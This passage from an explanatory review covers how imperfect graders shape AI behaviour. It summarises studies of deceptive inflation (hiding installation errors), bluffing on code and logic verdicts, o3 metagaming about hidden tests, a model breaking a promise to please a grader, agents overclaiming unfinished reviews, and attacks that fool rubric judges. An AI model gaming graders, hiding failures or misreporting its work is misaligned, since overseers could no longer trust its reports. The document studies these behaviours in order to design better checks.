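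The one-line warning also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that Sonnet corrected in response to contradictory notes, from 30% to 12%. Across the four judges, about a third of such corrections came from a useful new check that the note had prompted, and the rest came from deference or from reweighing the same evidence.

Even with the corrections included, the notes lowered Opus's accuracy from 76.3% to 62.3% and left Sonnet's almost unchanged, at 75.1%. This was a severe test because every note contradicted the judge, so the notes were right only when the judge was wrong, about a quarter of the time. A real reviewer should be right more often. A developer with such a reviewer could have the judge record its verdict before seeing the reviewer's opinion, so that a disagreement leads to another check instead of being hidden in the final score.

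## What models learn from graders that cannot check everything

When a grader accepts a false claim of success in training, the model becomes more likely to make similar claims, whereas the same mistake in an evaluation produces one wrong score. What the model learns depends on what the grader can see, what it assumes about the rest, and how much it rewards admitting failure.

### Rewarding what seems to have happened

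*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a mathematical theory of this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the theory, an evaluator sees only part of what an agent did, forms a belief about what happened, and rewards the agent based on that belief.

The true return of a run, G, is its value to the evaluator given everything that happened. The observed return is the average of G over all the runs that could have produced what the evaluator saw, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is:

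G_obs = sum of (believed probability of a run × true return of that run)

Suppose a refund is worth 1 and a missing refund is worth 0. If the evaluator sees only the message "I checked your order and issued the refund", and believes that 90% of such messages are true, the observed return is 0.9. The evaluator has then overestimated the return by 0.9 if the refund never went out, or underestimated it by 0.1 if it did.

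Standard training maximises the observed return, which can lead to two kinds of failure. Lang and colleagues define both by comparison with the behaviour that is truly best:

- In deceptive inflation, the agent causes more overestimation on average and earns a higher observed return.
- In overjustification, the agent causes less underestimation on average but achieves a lower true return. It spends effort on looking good that would have been better spent on the task.

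Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

### The hidden error message

In the main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on its graphics chips. The evaluator sees only a log. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, install CUDA with normal logging, or install it with a setting that suppresses error messages.

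Installing the drivers adds 1 to the agent's return, and a working CUDA installation adds another 10. A failed installation subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r because the evaluator dislikes it. Suppose r is 1 and the installation works half the time. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped after the drivers (a return of 1) or hid a failure (1 − 5 − 1 = −5). The observed return is therefore −2, while a log with an error message has a return of 1 − 5 = −4.

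| Agent's choice | True return | Observed return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Install CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training selects the third option, although the evaluator would prefer the second if they could see everything. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5.

A more suspicious evaluator would stop this. If p is the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure when the log is silent, hiding pays when 1 − p(5 + r) is greater than −4, or:

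p < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the agent learns to log its errors only if the evaluator assigns a probability above 83% to a hidden failure when no error is logged. In simulations, the agent's behaviour changed exactly at the threshold the formula predicted.

But a suspicious evaluator can cause overjustification, in which training favors a worse action because it leaves a clearer record. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping after installing the drivers has the best true return, 1, but its observed return is −4.4 because it leaves a silent log. Attempting the installation with normal logging has a true and observed return of −2.5, so training selects it over stopping.

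Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, and training selects behaviour that isn't truly optimal over behaviour that is, then the selected behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

A developer who knew what the evaluator could see and believe might try to correct for it. This correction led to the best behaviour in three of four small tests where ordinary training went wrong, although the researchers attribute one of the three to luck. The correction can fail because some facts do not affect the evaluator's choices. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how the evaluator values each case separately.

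### From human evaluators to AI graders

The theory assumes unlimited comparison data and a human evaluator with a fixed belief, whose choices are noisy but follow the expected return. Applying it to AI graders is an inference, but the central step doesn't depend on who the evaluator is. A grader that can't distinguish two runs can't reward one more than the other, except by chance. A reward model trained on choices that people made from partial evidence will also tend to learn the observed return.

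An LLM judge may not form a coherent estimate of what happened. The judges in Advani's study gave lower failure scores to confidently worded messages, so an agent could gain reward from its tone as well as from its claims.

Lang and colleagues also assume that the environment determines what the evaluator sees. They mention an AI system that manages someone's money and falsely reports that it is growing, but they exclude such cases from their analysis. An agent's closing message is also a self-report that could be false. The agent needs the right setting to hide an error but can simply write "issued the refund", so the incentive to mislead may be stronger when a grader relies on the message.

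It also matters that the grader's belief stays fixed during training. If an evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, the average observed return would equal the average true return. A grader might start training with an accurate belief that 90% of refund messages are true. If training then makes the agent send the message more often whether or not the refund went out, a smaller share of the messages will be true, but a grader that nobody updates will still score them as if 90% were.

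Lang and colleagues cite two other 2024 studies, Denison et al. and Wen et al., as evidence that RLHF can make language models behave deceptively when evaluators have partial information or limited time.

### What an honest admission has to earn

Suppose an agent has failed to issue a refund and is about to write its closing message. A false claim of success earns q if the grader doesn't check it and −k if the grader does, and the grader checks with probability d. An honest admission of failure earns a. Honesty pays better when:

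a > (1 − d)q − dk

With hypothetical values of 0.9 for q, 0.2 for d and 1 for k, the false claim earns 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 on average, so an admission has to earn more than 0.52.

Many simple scoring rules don't achieve this. If the only criterion is whether the customer got the refund, an honest admission scores 0 (a = 0), and so does a false claim that the grader catches (k = 0). The false claim then has the higher expected score unless the grader checks every time. Raising k to 1 while keeping a at 0 would give honesty the higher expected score once the grader checked more than 0.9/1.9, or 47%, of claims.

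The threshold also applies only if the agent knows it has failed. If the agent assigns probability s to the refund having gone through, and a true claim always earns 0.9, then the expected reward for claiming success is 0.9s + 0.52(1 − s), or 0.52 + 0.38s. When an admission earns 0.6, claiming success has the higher expected reward whenever s is above about 0.21. To make the agent claim success only when it is more likely than not to be right, the developer would have to raise the reward for saying that the task may have failed to 0.71.

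The reward for admitting failure also has to be lower than the reward for success, or the agent has no reason to attempt the task. The grader may also be unable to verify the admission, since an agent that never tried can write the same one as an agent that tried and failed.

### When bluffing pays more than trying

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar threshold by training small language models. In one task, the model classifies a Python function as correct or buggy. A "buggy" answer must include an input on which the function fails, and a program can check that input. No test can confirm a "correct" answer, because a function may pass every available test and still have a bug.

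The reward pays b for "correct" without checking, r for "buggy" with a valid failing input, and nothing for "buggy" with an invalid one. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. If the model finds a valid input with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average. The simplest prediction is therefore that honesty survives when:

pr / b > 1

In a second task, the model receives some facts and rules and has to say whether a conclusion follows, with a proof if it does. An invalid proof could be an honest failure to prove a conclusion that does follow, or a bluff about one that doesn't. A checker can't tell which without already knowing whether the conclusion follows, so any partial credit for honest failures also goes to bluffs.

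In this logic task, the developer can avoid the problem by rewarding only valid proofs, because a model can prove either answer. Models trained that way stayed 90% to 99.5% honest. In their other runs, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded unproved claims to imitate tasks such as program correctness, where one answer has no proof that a checker can accept.

Across two code models, four versions of the logic task and a set of school maths problems, no run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which the researchers define as giving the honest verdict in at most 20% of the relevant cases. But a ratio slightly above 1 wasn't always enough for good results. These are the outcomes for one of the code models after 100 training steps, with one run at each ratio:

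| pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 45% |

At a ratio of 1.25, the model first stopped calling any programs buggy, then slowly recovered. Bottman and Oblomkov trace this dip to the correct programs in the training set. Updates that reinforce the answer "correct" on those programs also make the model more likely to give that answer for buggy ones. This effect weakens once the model answers consistently on the correct programs. When they trained the model on buggy programs alone, the dip disappeared, but the model ended up calling every correct program buggy.

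At a ratio of 3, the effect was the opposite. The large reward for finding bugs led the model to call more than half of the correct programs buggy. Raising the reward for an honest verdict therefore helps only up to a point, because the model may start giving that verdict when it is false.

The maths problems show the same danger with abstention, because a large penalty for wrong answers stopped the model from giving answers it could work out as well as from guessing. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost points. With a penalty of about 9.4, the model in both runs ended up saying "I don't know" on at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

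### Why a real check can rescue honesty

The paper's title refers to what happens just below the threshold. Bluffing earns more reward at first, so honest attempts become less common. But a checker rewards honest attempts only when they are valid, so the remaining attempts improve and p rises. If p rises fast enough, honesty starts to earn more reward than bluffing before honest attempts disappear.

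To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's initial success rate, so both rewards had the same expected value at the start. On the easier logic task, with pr/b at 0.95, honesty fell in all four checker runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In all four lottery runs, it fell to 1% or less. The success rate in the checker runs had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised pr/b to about 1.06.

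The checker prevents collapse only in a narrow range of ratios. At a ratio of 0.80, every run collapsed even with the checker. The researchers therefore suggest rewarding verified honesty heavily at first, then cutting the reward once the model has improved. On the harder logic task, three runs that followed this schedule ended 78% to 82% honest, while three that trained at the lower reward from the start ended 20% to 47% honest.

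The researchers tested whether models that call false answers "correct" or "derivable" have lost the ability to recognise them as false. Before reinforcement learning began, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to separate true conclusions from false ones. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed on the easier logic task, calling almost every conclusion derivable. The probe still ranked true conclusions above false ones 92% to 99% of the time. The information was therefore still present, which supports calling the behaviour a bluff, but a probe can't show whether the model used that information when it answered.

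These models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the results come from a single run. The experiments used fixed rewards and exact checkers. An LLM judge that sometimes accepts an invalid proof would also reward some failed attempts, which would weaken the incentive to improve them.

### Learning only from rejections

A developer could also refuse to treat an acceptance as a sign of success. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, studied checks that can show an answer is wrong but can't show it is right. They first measured how reliable such checks were on answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

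| Task and check | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that the check rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests | 100% | 21% | 91% |
| TACO (code), public tests | 100% | 65% | 88% |
| ZebraLogic, constraint checks | 100% | 73% | 35% |
| OlympiadBench (maths), LLM looking for errors | 96% | 46% | 13% |

Rejections were almost always correct, but on two of the four tasks most accepted answers were wrong, and ordinary reinforcement learning rewards every accepted answer.

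Their method, NOPO, uses only the rejections. For each problem, the model writes 16 answers, and the update makes the rejected ones less likely. Two features keep this from damaging the model. The update has less effect on a rejected answer once the model is much less likely to write it than the original model was. The strength of the update also depends on how many of the 16 answers passed. If four did, the update has a quarter of its full strength, and if none did, there is no update, because the rejections alone don't show what the model should write instead.

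Xu and colleagues mainly measured the share of problems for which at least one of 16 answers was correct. Averaged over five benchmarks, this share rose from 46.9% to 52.9% for the smaller model with NOPO, and to 48.9% with GRPO, which rewards accepted answers. For a larger model, it rose from 44.9% to 52.1% with NOPO and to 48.3% with GRPO.

GRPO did better when the model had only one attempt, even though some of its rewards went to wrong answers. On CodeContests, a single answer was correct 37.2% of the time after GRPO and 26.9% after NOPO, compared with 25.0% before training. With 512 attempts, the model solved more problems after NOPO (67.0%) than after GRPO (48.5%). GRPO seems to concentrate the model on a few kinds of answer, while NOPO preserves more variety.

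NOPO also depends on a check that catches enough failures. On the maths problems, where the LLM caught only about one in ten wrong answers, GRPO slightly outperformed NOPO for the larger model.

The study measured correct answers rather than honest reports, but the approach could apply to agents, because a tool log can contradict some claims of success and leave others unconfirmed. Penalizing only the contradicted claims would avoid rewarding the unconfirmed ones, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce them. Making one message less likely makes others more likely, and those may include false claims that the log can't contradict.

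### Guessing what the grader rewards

Besides responding to rewards, some models reason explicitly about how a grader will score them. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes this behaviour in o3, a reasoning model, and in newer models. "Metagaming" means reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario in the prompt. In one test, the model reasoned about whether "hidden tests" would run after it submitted its code and detect how it had got around the requirements.

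OpenAI examined versions of o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning that focused on capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model said it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training hadn't included tests of that kind. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both alignment and capability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming rose on one test even though the reasoning stayed about the same length.

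These guesses can be wrong. A model may correctly recognise a safety test but conclude that the grader rewards following every instruction, when the test is meant to reward refusing a dangerous one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) quotes a model that had promised not to edit something. While reasoning about what the environment was testing, the model concluded that training rewarded a certain coding style more strongly than keeping promises, so it should break the promise. The researchers describe its guess as tangential to what the evaluation was testing.

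Reasoning about a grader doesn't prove that the model acts on its conclusion. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this by changing what a model believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents implied the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the copies:

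grader gap = rate of list comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second copy

If the first copy used list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, for example, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. It matters that the grader and another authority disagree, because otherwise a model that learned graders like list comprehensions might assume that users like them too, and write them to be helpful.

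The gap tended to grow from early to late versions of o3 during the same kind of capabilities training. The gaps stayed small when the documents involved no grader and instead put users, leadership and an invented EU law in conflict. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. That version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

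Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. One copy learned that graders reward finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the opposite. On two tests, about breaking a promise and falsifying records, the late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it believed graders rewarded.

This is good evidence that beliefs about graders can cause dishonest behaviour, because the researchers changed the beliefs and the behaviour then changed. The researchers also checked whether the models had seen through the invented documents. They used other models to search about 21,000 samples from the o3 family for signs of this, reviewed the four most suspicious, and found none in which the model thought the information was fake. However, the search could find only doubts that the model had written down.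 The results also come from versions of o3 that hadn't yet had safety training, so they don't show how the released model would behave.

Safety training barely changed the rate of metagaming in a test with an impossible coding task, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test about falsifying records, the rate fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for better reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. In ordinary use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses.

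A model that acts on a guess about its grader can also go wrong on tasks the grader can fully check. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late version of o3 answered "4". Any grader could have checked the answer if the user's request had been the only criterion.

### Claims of work that never happened

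These studies suggest why an agent might learn to report work it hasn't done, but they may not explain the false reports that users see. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents' reports with records of their work. In runs where GPT-5.6 models hadn't completed a review, 48.4% of their reports claimed that they had, and 93.6% were misleading. Nearly half of these reports therefore misled the reader without claiming that the review was complete.

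The paper attributes overclaiming to pressure throughout training to appear finished, but it states this only as a belief. It measured how often the agents overclaimed, not what their graders had rewarded. The explanation fits the theory of Lang and colleagues, but agents could overclaim at the same rates for other reasons, such as losing track of what they have done in a long task.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found a more mundane cause for one kind of false report. The study checked failed runs from 13 models for invented tool results. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for a small open model. Among the proprietary models, 469 failed runs contained no tool call, and in 462 of those the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same output. The test software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start.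 The answer stated the result the model had predicted.

A different interface can change this behaviour without further training. One Qwen model called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. The grader therefore doesn't account for all of the invented results, and changing it wouldn't fix the ones caused by the software. But the software doesn't explain everything either, since the model still wrote a confident answer before it had a result.

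According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, OpenAI reported reducing o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. In the threshold above, this reward raises a. Using impossible tasks helps because the grader knows in advance that any claim of success is false. GPT-5.6, a later model, still has high rates of false claims, but this doesn't show that the method failed, because the comparison doesn't include a GPT-5.6 model trained without it.

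A more direct test of the grader's role would train two copies of the same agent on the same tasks. The first copy's grader would get only the agent's closing message, while the second copy's grader would also get the database. If the first copy then made more false claims on new tasks that both copies had failed, the difference would come from what the graders could check.

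## Measuring whether a grader applies the stated criteria

Developers usually check a grader by comparing its verdicts with people's, but a grader can reach high agreement for the wrong reason. The reward model in the earlier formatting example usually picked the correct answer just by rewarding layout.

The human labels can also mislead. Each label normally records one verdict, even if the person who gave it thought another was just as reasonable. A grader that chooses the other verdict then counts as wrong.

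### How much of a verdict the criteria explain

*When Judgment Becomes Noise*, by Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), describes a test that needs no human labels. If a judge scores a response on each criterion and then gives an overall verdict, the criterion scores should largely predict the verdict.

The researchers applied this test to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests from users of Chatbot Arena. The judge compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each criterion, it picks one of five options, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". It then gives an overall verdict on the same scale. The prompt forbids any other criteria.

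A regression finds the weights that best predict the verdicts from the criterion scores:

predicted verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + … + b₅ × style

The unexplained share measures how far the predictions miss:

unexplained share = sum of (verdict − predicted verdict)² / sum of (verdict − average verdict)²

A share of 0% means the criterion scores predict every verdict exactly, and 100% means they predict no better than the average verdict does. A second version of the regression adds squares and products of the scores, which allows for rules such as counting style only when the answer is correct. The table uses the version that fits better.

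| Judge | Unexplained share |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow the rubric they are given. Judges differ widely, but an unstated criterion is only one of several possible causes of a high unexplained share.

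Suppose a judge compares pairs of answers on only two criteria, correctness and style, scoring each +1 if A is better and −1 if B is better. It also gives an overall verdict on the same scale, which matches its correctness score on factual questions and its style score on creative ones. Half the questions are factual and half are creative. Within each type, the two scores agree on half the pairs and conflict on the rest.

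The regression gives each criterion a weight of 0.5. When both criteria favour A, it correctly predicts +1. When they conflict, it predicts 0, but the actual verdict is +1 or −1, depending on the type of question. The criteria conflict in half the pairs, so the unexplained share is 50%, even though the judge based every verdict on a stated criterion. Adding squared and product terms doesn't help, because the same two scores lead to opposite verdicts on different types of question.

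A judge that uses an unstated criterion can have the same unexplained share as one that only makes random errors. For example, one judge might follow correctness in 70% of pairs and pick the longer answer in the remaining 30%, while another follows correctness but gives the opposite verdict at random 15% of the time. If length is unrelated to correctness and style, both have an unexplained share of 51%.

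The first two explanations are plausible for these results. The judges' prompt included an instruction to consider how much each criterion should count for the particular task, so a judge that followed it would have changed its weights from one question to the next. Squares and products explained only another 2 to 4 percentage points, which makes a simple nonlinear rule unlikely but doesn't rule out weights that depend on the question.

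Some of the noise arose because the software recorded a tie whenever it couldn't find a score in a judge's output. This happened for 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's criterion scores and 8% to 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's, depending on the setup. These failures are too few to account for most of DeepSeek's unexplained share, but they make the comparison between the two judges less fair.

Fitting separate weights for each type of question would show how much of the variation comes from changing priorities, and repeating the same comparisons would show how much is random. Adding length to the regression could suggest that it is an unstated criterion, and editing the length of responses could then test this.

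A low unexplained share can also be misleading. A judge might choose a winner by tone and then adjust the criterion scores to match, so the scores would predict its verdicts very well. Or it might always weight correctness at 70% and concision at 30%, although the rubric contains no weights. The scores would then predict its verdicts perfectly, but the verdicts could still lack what Pan and colleagues call specification support.

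Feuer and colleagues found that the judges barely distinguished between criteria. In one setup, the rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. Part of this correlation may reflect real differences in quality, because the models compared ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A much better model may well write answers that are more correct, more complete and better written.

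The benchmark's final rankings hide most of this variation. Arena-Hard Auto combines the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which estimate each model's strength from its wins and losses. After that step, the criterion ratings explained 99.8% of the variation in the overall ratings. The researchers see this as a false appearance of stability. Averaging over 500 requests does reduce random noise, so a ranking can be more reliable than the verdicts behind it, but averaging doesn't remove a consistent preference for, say, long answers.

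### When more than one rating is reasonable

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines the labels that developers use to check judges. It uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a single rater finds more than one rating reasonable. This differs from ordinary disagreement, in which each rater may be sure of a different answer.

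Most labelling tasks use forced choice, so a rater who thinks a comment could reasonably count as toxic or not toxic still has to pick one. The alternative is to collect a response set, which contains every rating the rater finds reasonable.

Suppose 50% of raters think only "toxic" is a reasonable label for a comment, 20% think only "not toxic" is, and 30% would accept either. If the last group splits evenly when forced to choose, the result is 65% toxic and 35% not toxic. A second comment gets the same result if 65% of raters are sure it is toxic and 35% are sure it isn't. Response sets distinguish the two comments, because 80% of raters accept "toxic" and 50% accept "not toxic" for the first, compared with 65% and 35% for the second.

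Neither recruiting more raters nor keeping the full split of votes instead of the majority would help. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people choose, forced choices reveal the response sets only if raters have instructions for what to do when several answers seem right. In this example, it would be enough to add a "maybe" option and instruct raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

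The choice of method can change which judge looks best. For example, 60 of 100 comments might have one reasonable rating and the other 40 might have two. When people have to choose one, they might label all 40 ambiguous comments "toxic".

- Judge P rates all 60 clear comments correctly. It accepts both ratings for the ambiguous ones, but answers "not toxic" when forced to choose.
- Judge Q gets 10 of the clear comments wrong. It accepts only "toxic" for the ambiguous ones.

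With forced choice, Q agrees with people on 90 comments and P on 60. With response sets, P matches them on all 100 and Q on 50.

A preprint of the paper reports a similar reversal in a real toxicity task with eight judges. Under forced choice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small ranked second to last. When Guerdan and colleagues used response sets instead, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. In the published version, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the judge selected using forced choice performed up to 31% worse than the one selected using response sets.

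These comparisons treat response sets as the correct standard. The researchers' reason is that users of the judge have different needs. A moderator may want to remove any comment that is toxic under some reasonable interpretation, while another user may want to remove only the clear cases. Response sets let each of them decide how to treat ambiguous comments, whereas with forced choice the raters have already decided, and users can't tell how. But a careless or hesitant rater may include ratings in a response set that aren't defensible.

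### An exam rule with two readings

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, by Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), gives a detailed example of a rule that experts read differently. Twenty-six LLM judges and three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council graded the same 15 essay answers. They all received the question, the official grading rules, a model answer and the candidate's answer.

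Under the rules, an answer's score depends on whether its conclusion is correct and how good its reasoning is. An answer with a correct conclusion gets 0 to 1 points if its reasoning is unusable, 5 to 6 if it is acceptable and 7 to 8 if it is good. The rules don't specify which category applies when an answer reaches the right conclusion but doesn't cite the decisive section of the law, as happened in three of the 15 answers.

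| Grader | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Examiner A considered the reasoning in the first answer unusable, B and C considered it good, and Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro rated it acceptable. These three models' explanations for the three answers all mentioned the missing section, so their disagreement with the examiners was over how much the omission mattered.

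Most of the 26 judges, though, agreed with the majority of examiners. Twenty-two gave the three disputed answers an average score in or near the range used by B and C, and 16 of those averaged between 6 and 8. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A's average, but it was inconsistent, since it gave the first answer 5.5.

An average can hide how a judge reached its scores. GPT-5.4 Mini counts as agreeing with B and C, but in its explanations it called the reasoning wrong or incomplete and still put it in the "good" category because the conclusion was correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, so its average of 4.83 only looks like a compromise between the two readings.

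Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro. Without the three disputed answers, the figures were 0.73 and 0.79. The models' higher agreement therefore came almost entirely from those three answers, where the examiners had read the rules differently.

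A developer who chose the judge closest to the examiners' average would favour the lenient reading, because two of the three examiners held it. A judge that applied examiner A's reading would look inaccurate, even if that reading is equally defensible.

The study is small, with only three disputed answers, all to the same question, and one examiner on the stricter side. Examiner A also gave another answer to that question 0, while B and C gave it 4 and 3, so A may have graded the whole question more harshly. Each examiner had to choose a single score. If they had listed every score they considered defensible, the researchers could have checked whether A firmly rejected a 7 or merely preferred a 1.

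### Auditing a judge and its rubric together

Agreement with people can also fail to show whether a rubric is easy to exploit. *PReMISE*, by Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) at Amazon, treats a judge and its rubric as a single measuring instrument, because the same judge can give different scores when the rubric changes. In the paper's example, a judge whose rubric asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer might give a high score to a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days.

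The audit has four parts:

- Structural adequacy: three language models vote on whether each criterion covers a single behaviour, is free of contradictions, can be assessed from the available record, is concrete enough to apply and has a clear scope.
- Reliability: the researchers measure whether different judges agree, whether one judge repeats its own verdicts and whether rewording the rubric changes its scores.
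- Preference fit: they test how well a judge with the rubric predicts people's choices, how many of the criteria apply to a typical request and how far the criteria measure different things.
- Adversarial robustness: a language model tries to write responses that score well on a criterion while violating its purpose.

The robustness test produces the "verified fool rate". For each criterion, the attacking model writes 500 responses. An attack succeeds if the judge gives the response at least 7 out of 10 and another model, which doesn't see the score, confirms that the response exploits the criterion.

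Roy and colleagues audited rubrics from their own method and from five others: Inverse CAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule, CritiQ and AgentEval. All but AgentEval derive their rubrics from people's choices between pairs of responses. The table shows averages over four preference datasets.

| Rubric source | Matches people's choices | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Verdict varied over five runs | Verified fool rate |
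|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 67.5% | 0.56 | 37.8% | 51.7% |
| AutoRule | 68.2% | 0.51 | 25.9% | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 68.1% | 0.36 | 34.6% | 43.9% |
| AgentEval | 68.2% | 0.58 | 28.1% | 33.0% |
| Auto-Rubric | 68.7% | 0.32 | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 65.0% | 0.53 | 26.3% | 46.4% |

The five existing methods match people's choices at almost the same rate, yet their fool rates range from 30% to 52%. Agreement between judges doesn't identify the safer rubrics either, because judges can agree by all accepting the same bad response. Inverse CAI has the second-highest agreement and the highest fool rate, while Auto-Rubric is lowest on both.

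No rubric source did best on every measure. Auto-Rubric scores well in this table, but on one dataset only about 3% of its criteria applied to a typical request, compared with 58% for PReMISE before repair. When a rubric's criteria seldom apply, the judge's own preferences may determine much of the verdict.

The researchers also tested two repairs. The first kept only the criteria on which people's preferred response usually scored higher, and it raised agreement with people's choices from 65.0% to 68.6%. The second rewrote criteria to block successful attacks. It cut the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, but agreement stayed at about 65%, so a developer who measured only agreement would have missed the improvement.

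The audit is also further evidence that single verdicts are noisy. In one check, Roy and colleagues sampled the judge's verdict repeatedly without changing the rubric, and about 60% of its apparent errors became correct. Some correct verdicts would presumably have become wrong too, but the result suggests that many of the errors were not consistent misreadings of a criterion.

The fool rates are uncertain because the attacker, judge and verifier are all language models. Three people reviewed exploits that the verifier had flagged and confirmed 72.7% of them by majority vote, so the true rates may be lower. But a stronger attacker could find exploits that this one missed.

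### What each test can establish

Suppose a developer has 100 messages reporting a refund, and payment records show that 90 of the refunds went out. A judge receives each message with its payment record, but passes the 95 messages that mention an amount and fails the other five. Of the messages it passes, 88 are true, and three of those it fails are false, so the judge agrees with the records in 91 cases.

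That agreement is useful if future messages resemble these, and it may satisfy a developer who only needs a rough success rate, but it doesn't show that the judge read the records.

Explained variance wouldn't reveal the problem, because the judge marks a message "accurate" exactly when it passes the message, and so its accuracy scores predict its verdicts perfectly. Explained variance can show that a judge's overall verdicts are consistent with its own criterion scores, but not that those scores are consistent with the evidence.

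The developer could test this judge by changing only the record, from "paid" to "rejected". The verdict on the message should then switch from pass to fail, but this judge would pass it again. Earlier experiments used the same approach by reversing a criterion, withholding the evidence or comparing faulty runs with clean versions of the same runs. Such a test can establish whether a particular criterion or piece of evidence affects the verdict, provided it is repeated to measure random variation.

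Controlled tests cover only the changes researchers think to make, and they require a change whose correct effect is known. The rules don't determine what score the first Thai answer should have received. But a researcher could add a rule that an answer without the decisive section counts as unusable, then replace it with a rule that such an answer can still count as good. A judge that applies the stated rule should give 0 or 1 in the first case and could give 7 or 8 in the second.

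## Writing rubrics that leave less to the grader

When a test shows that a grader is applying criteria missing from its rubric, the developer can try to fix this by writing more of the standard into the rubric. How much this helps depends on whether anyone knows what a good answer looks like.

### Grading with and without a rubric

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters when the standard is explicit. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded all the answers. The rubrics combined the exam board's official answer with its criteria and score levels, where the board had published them.

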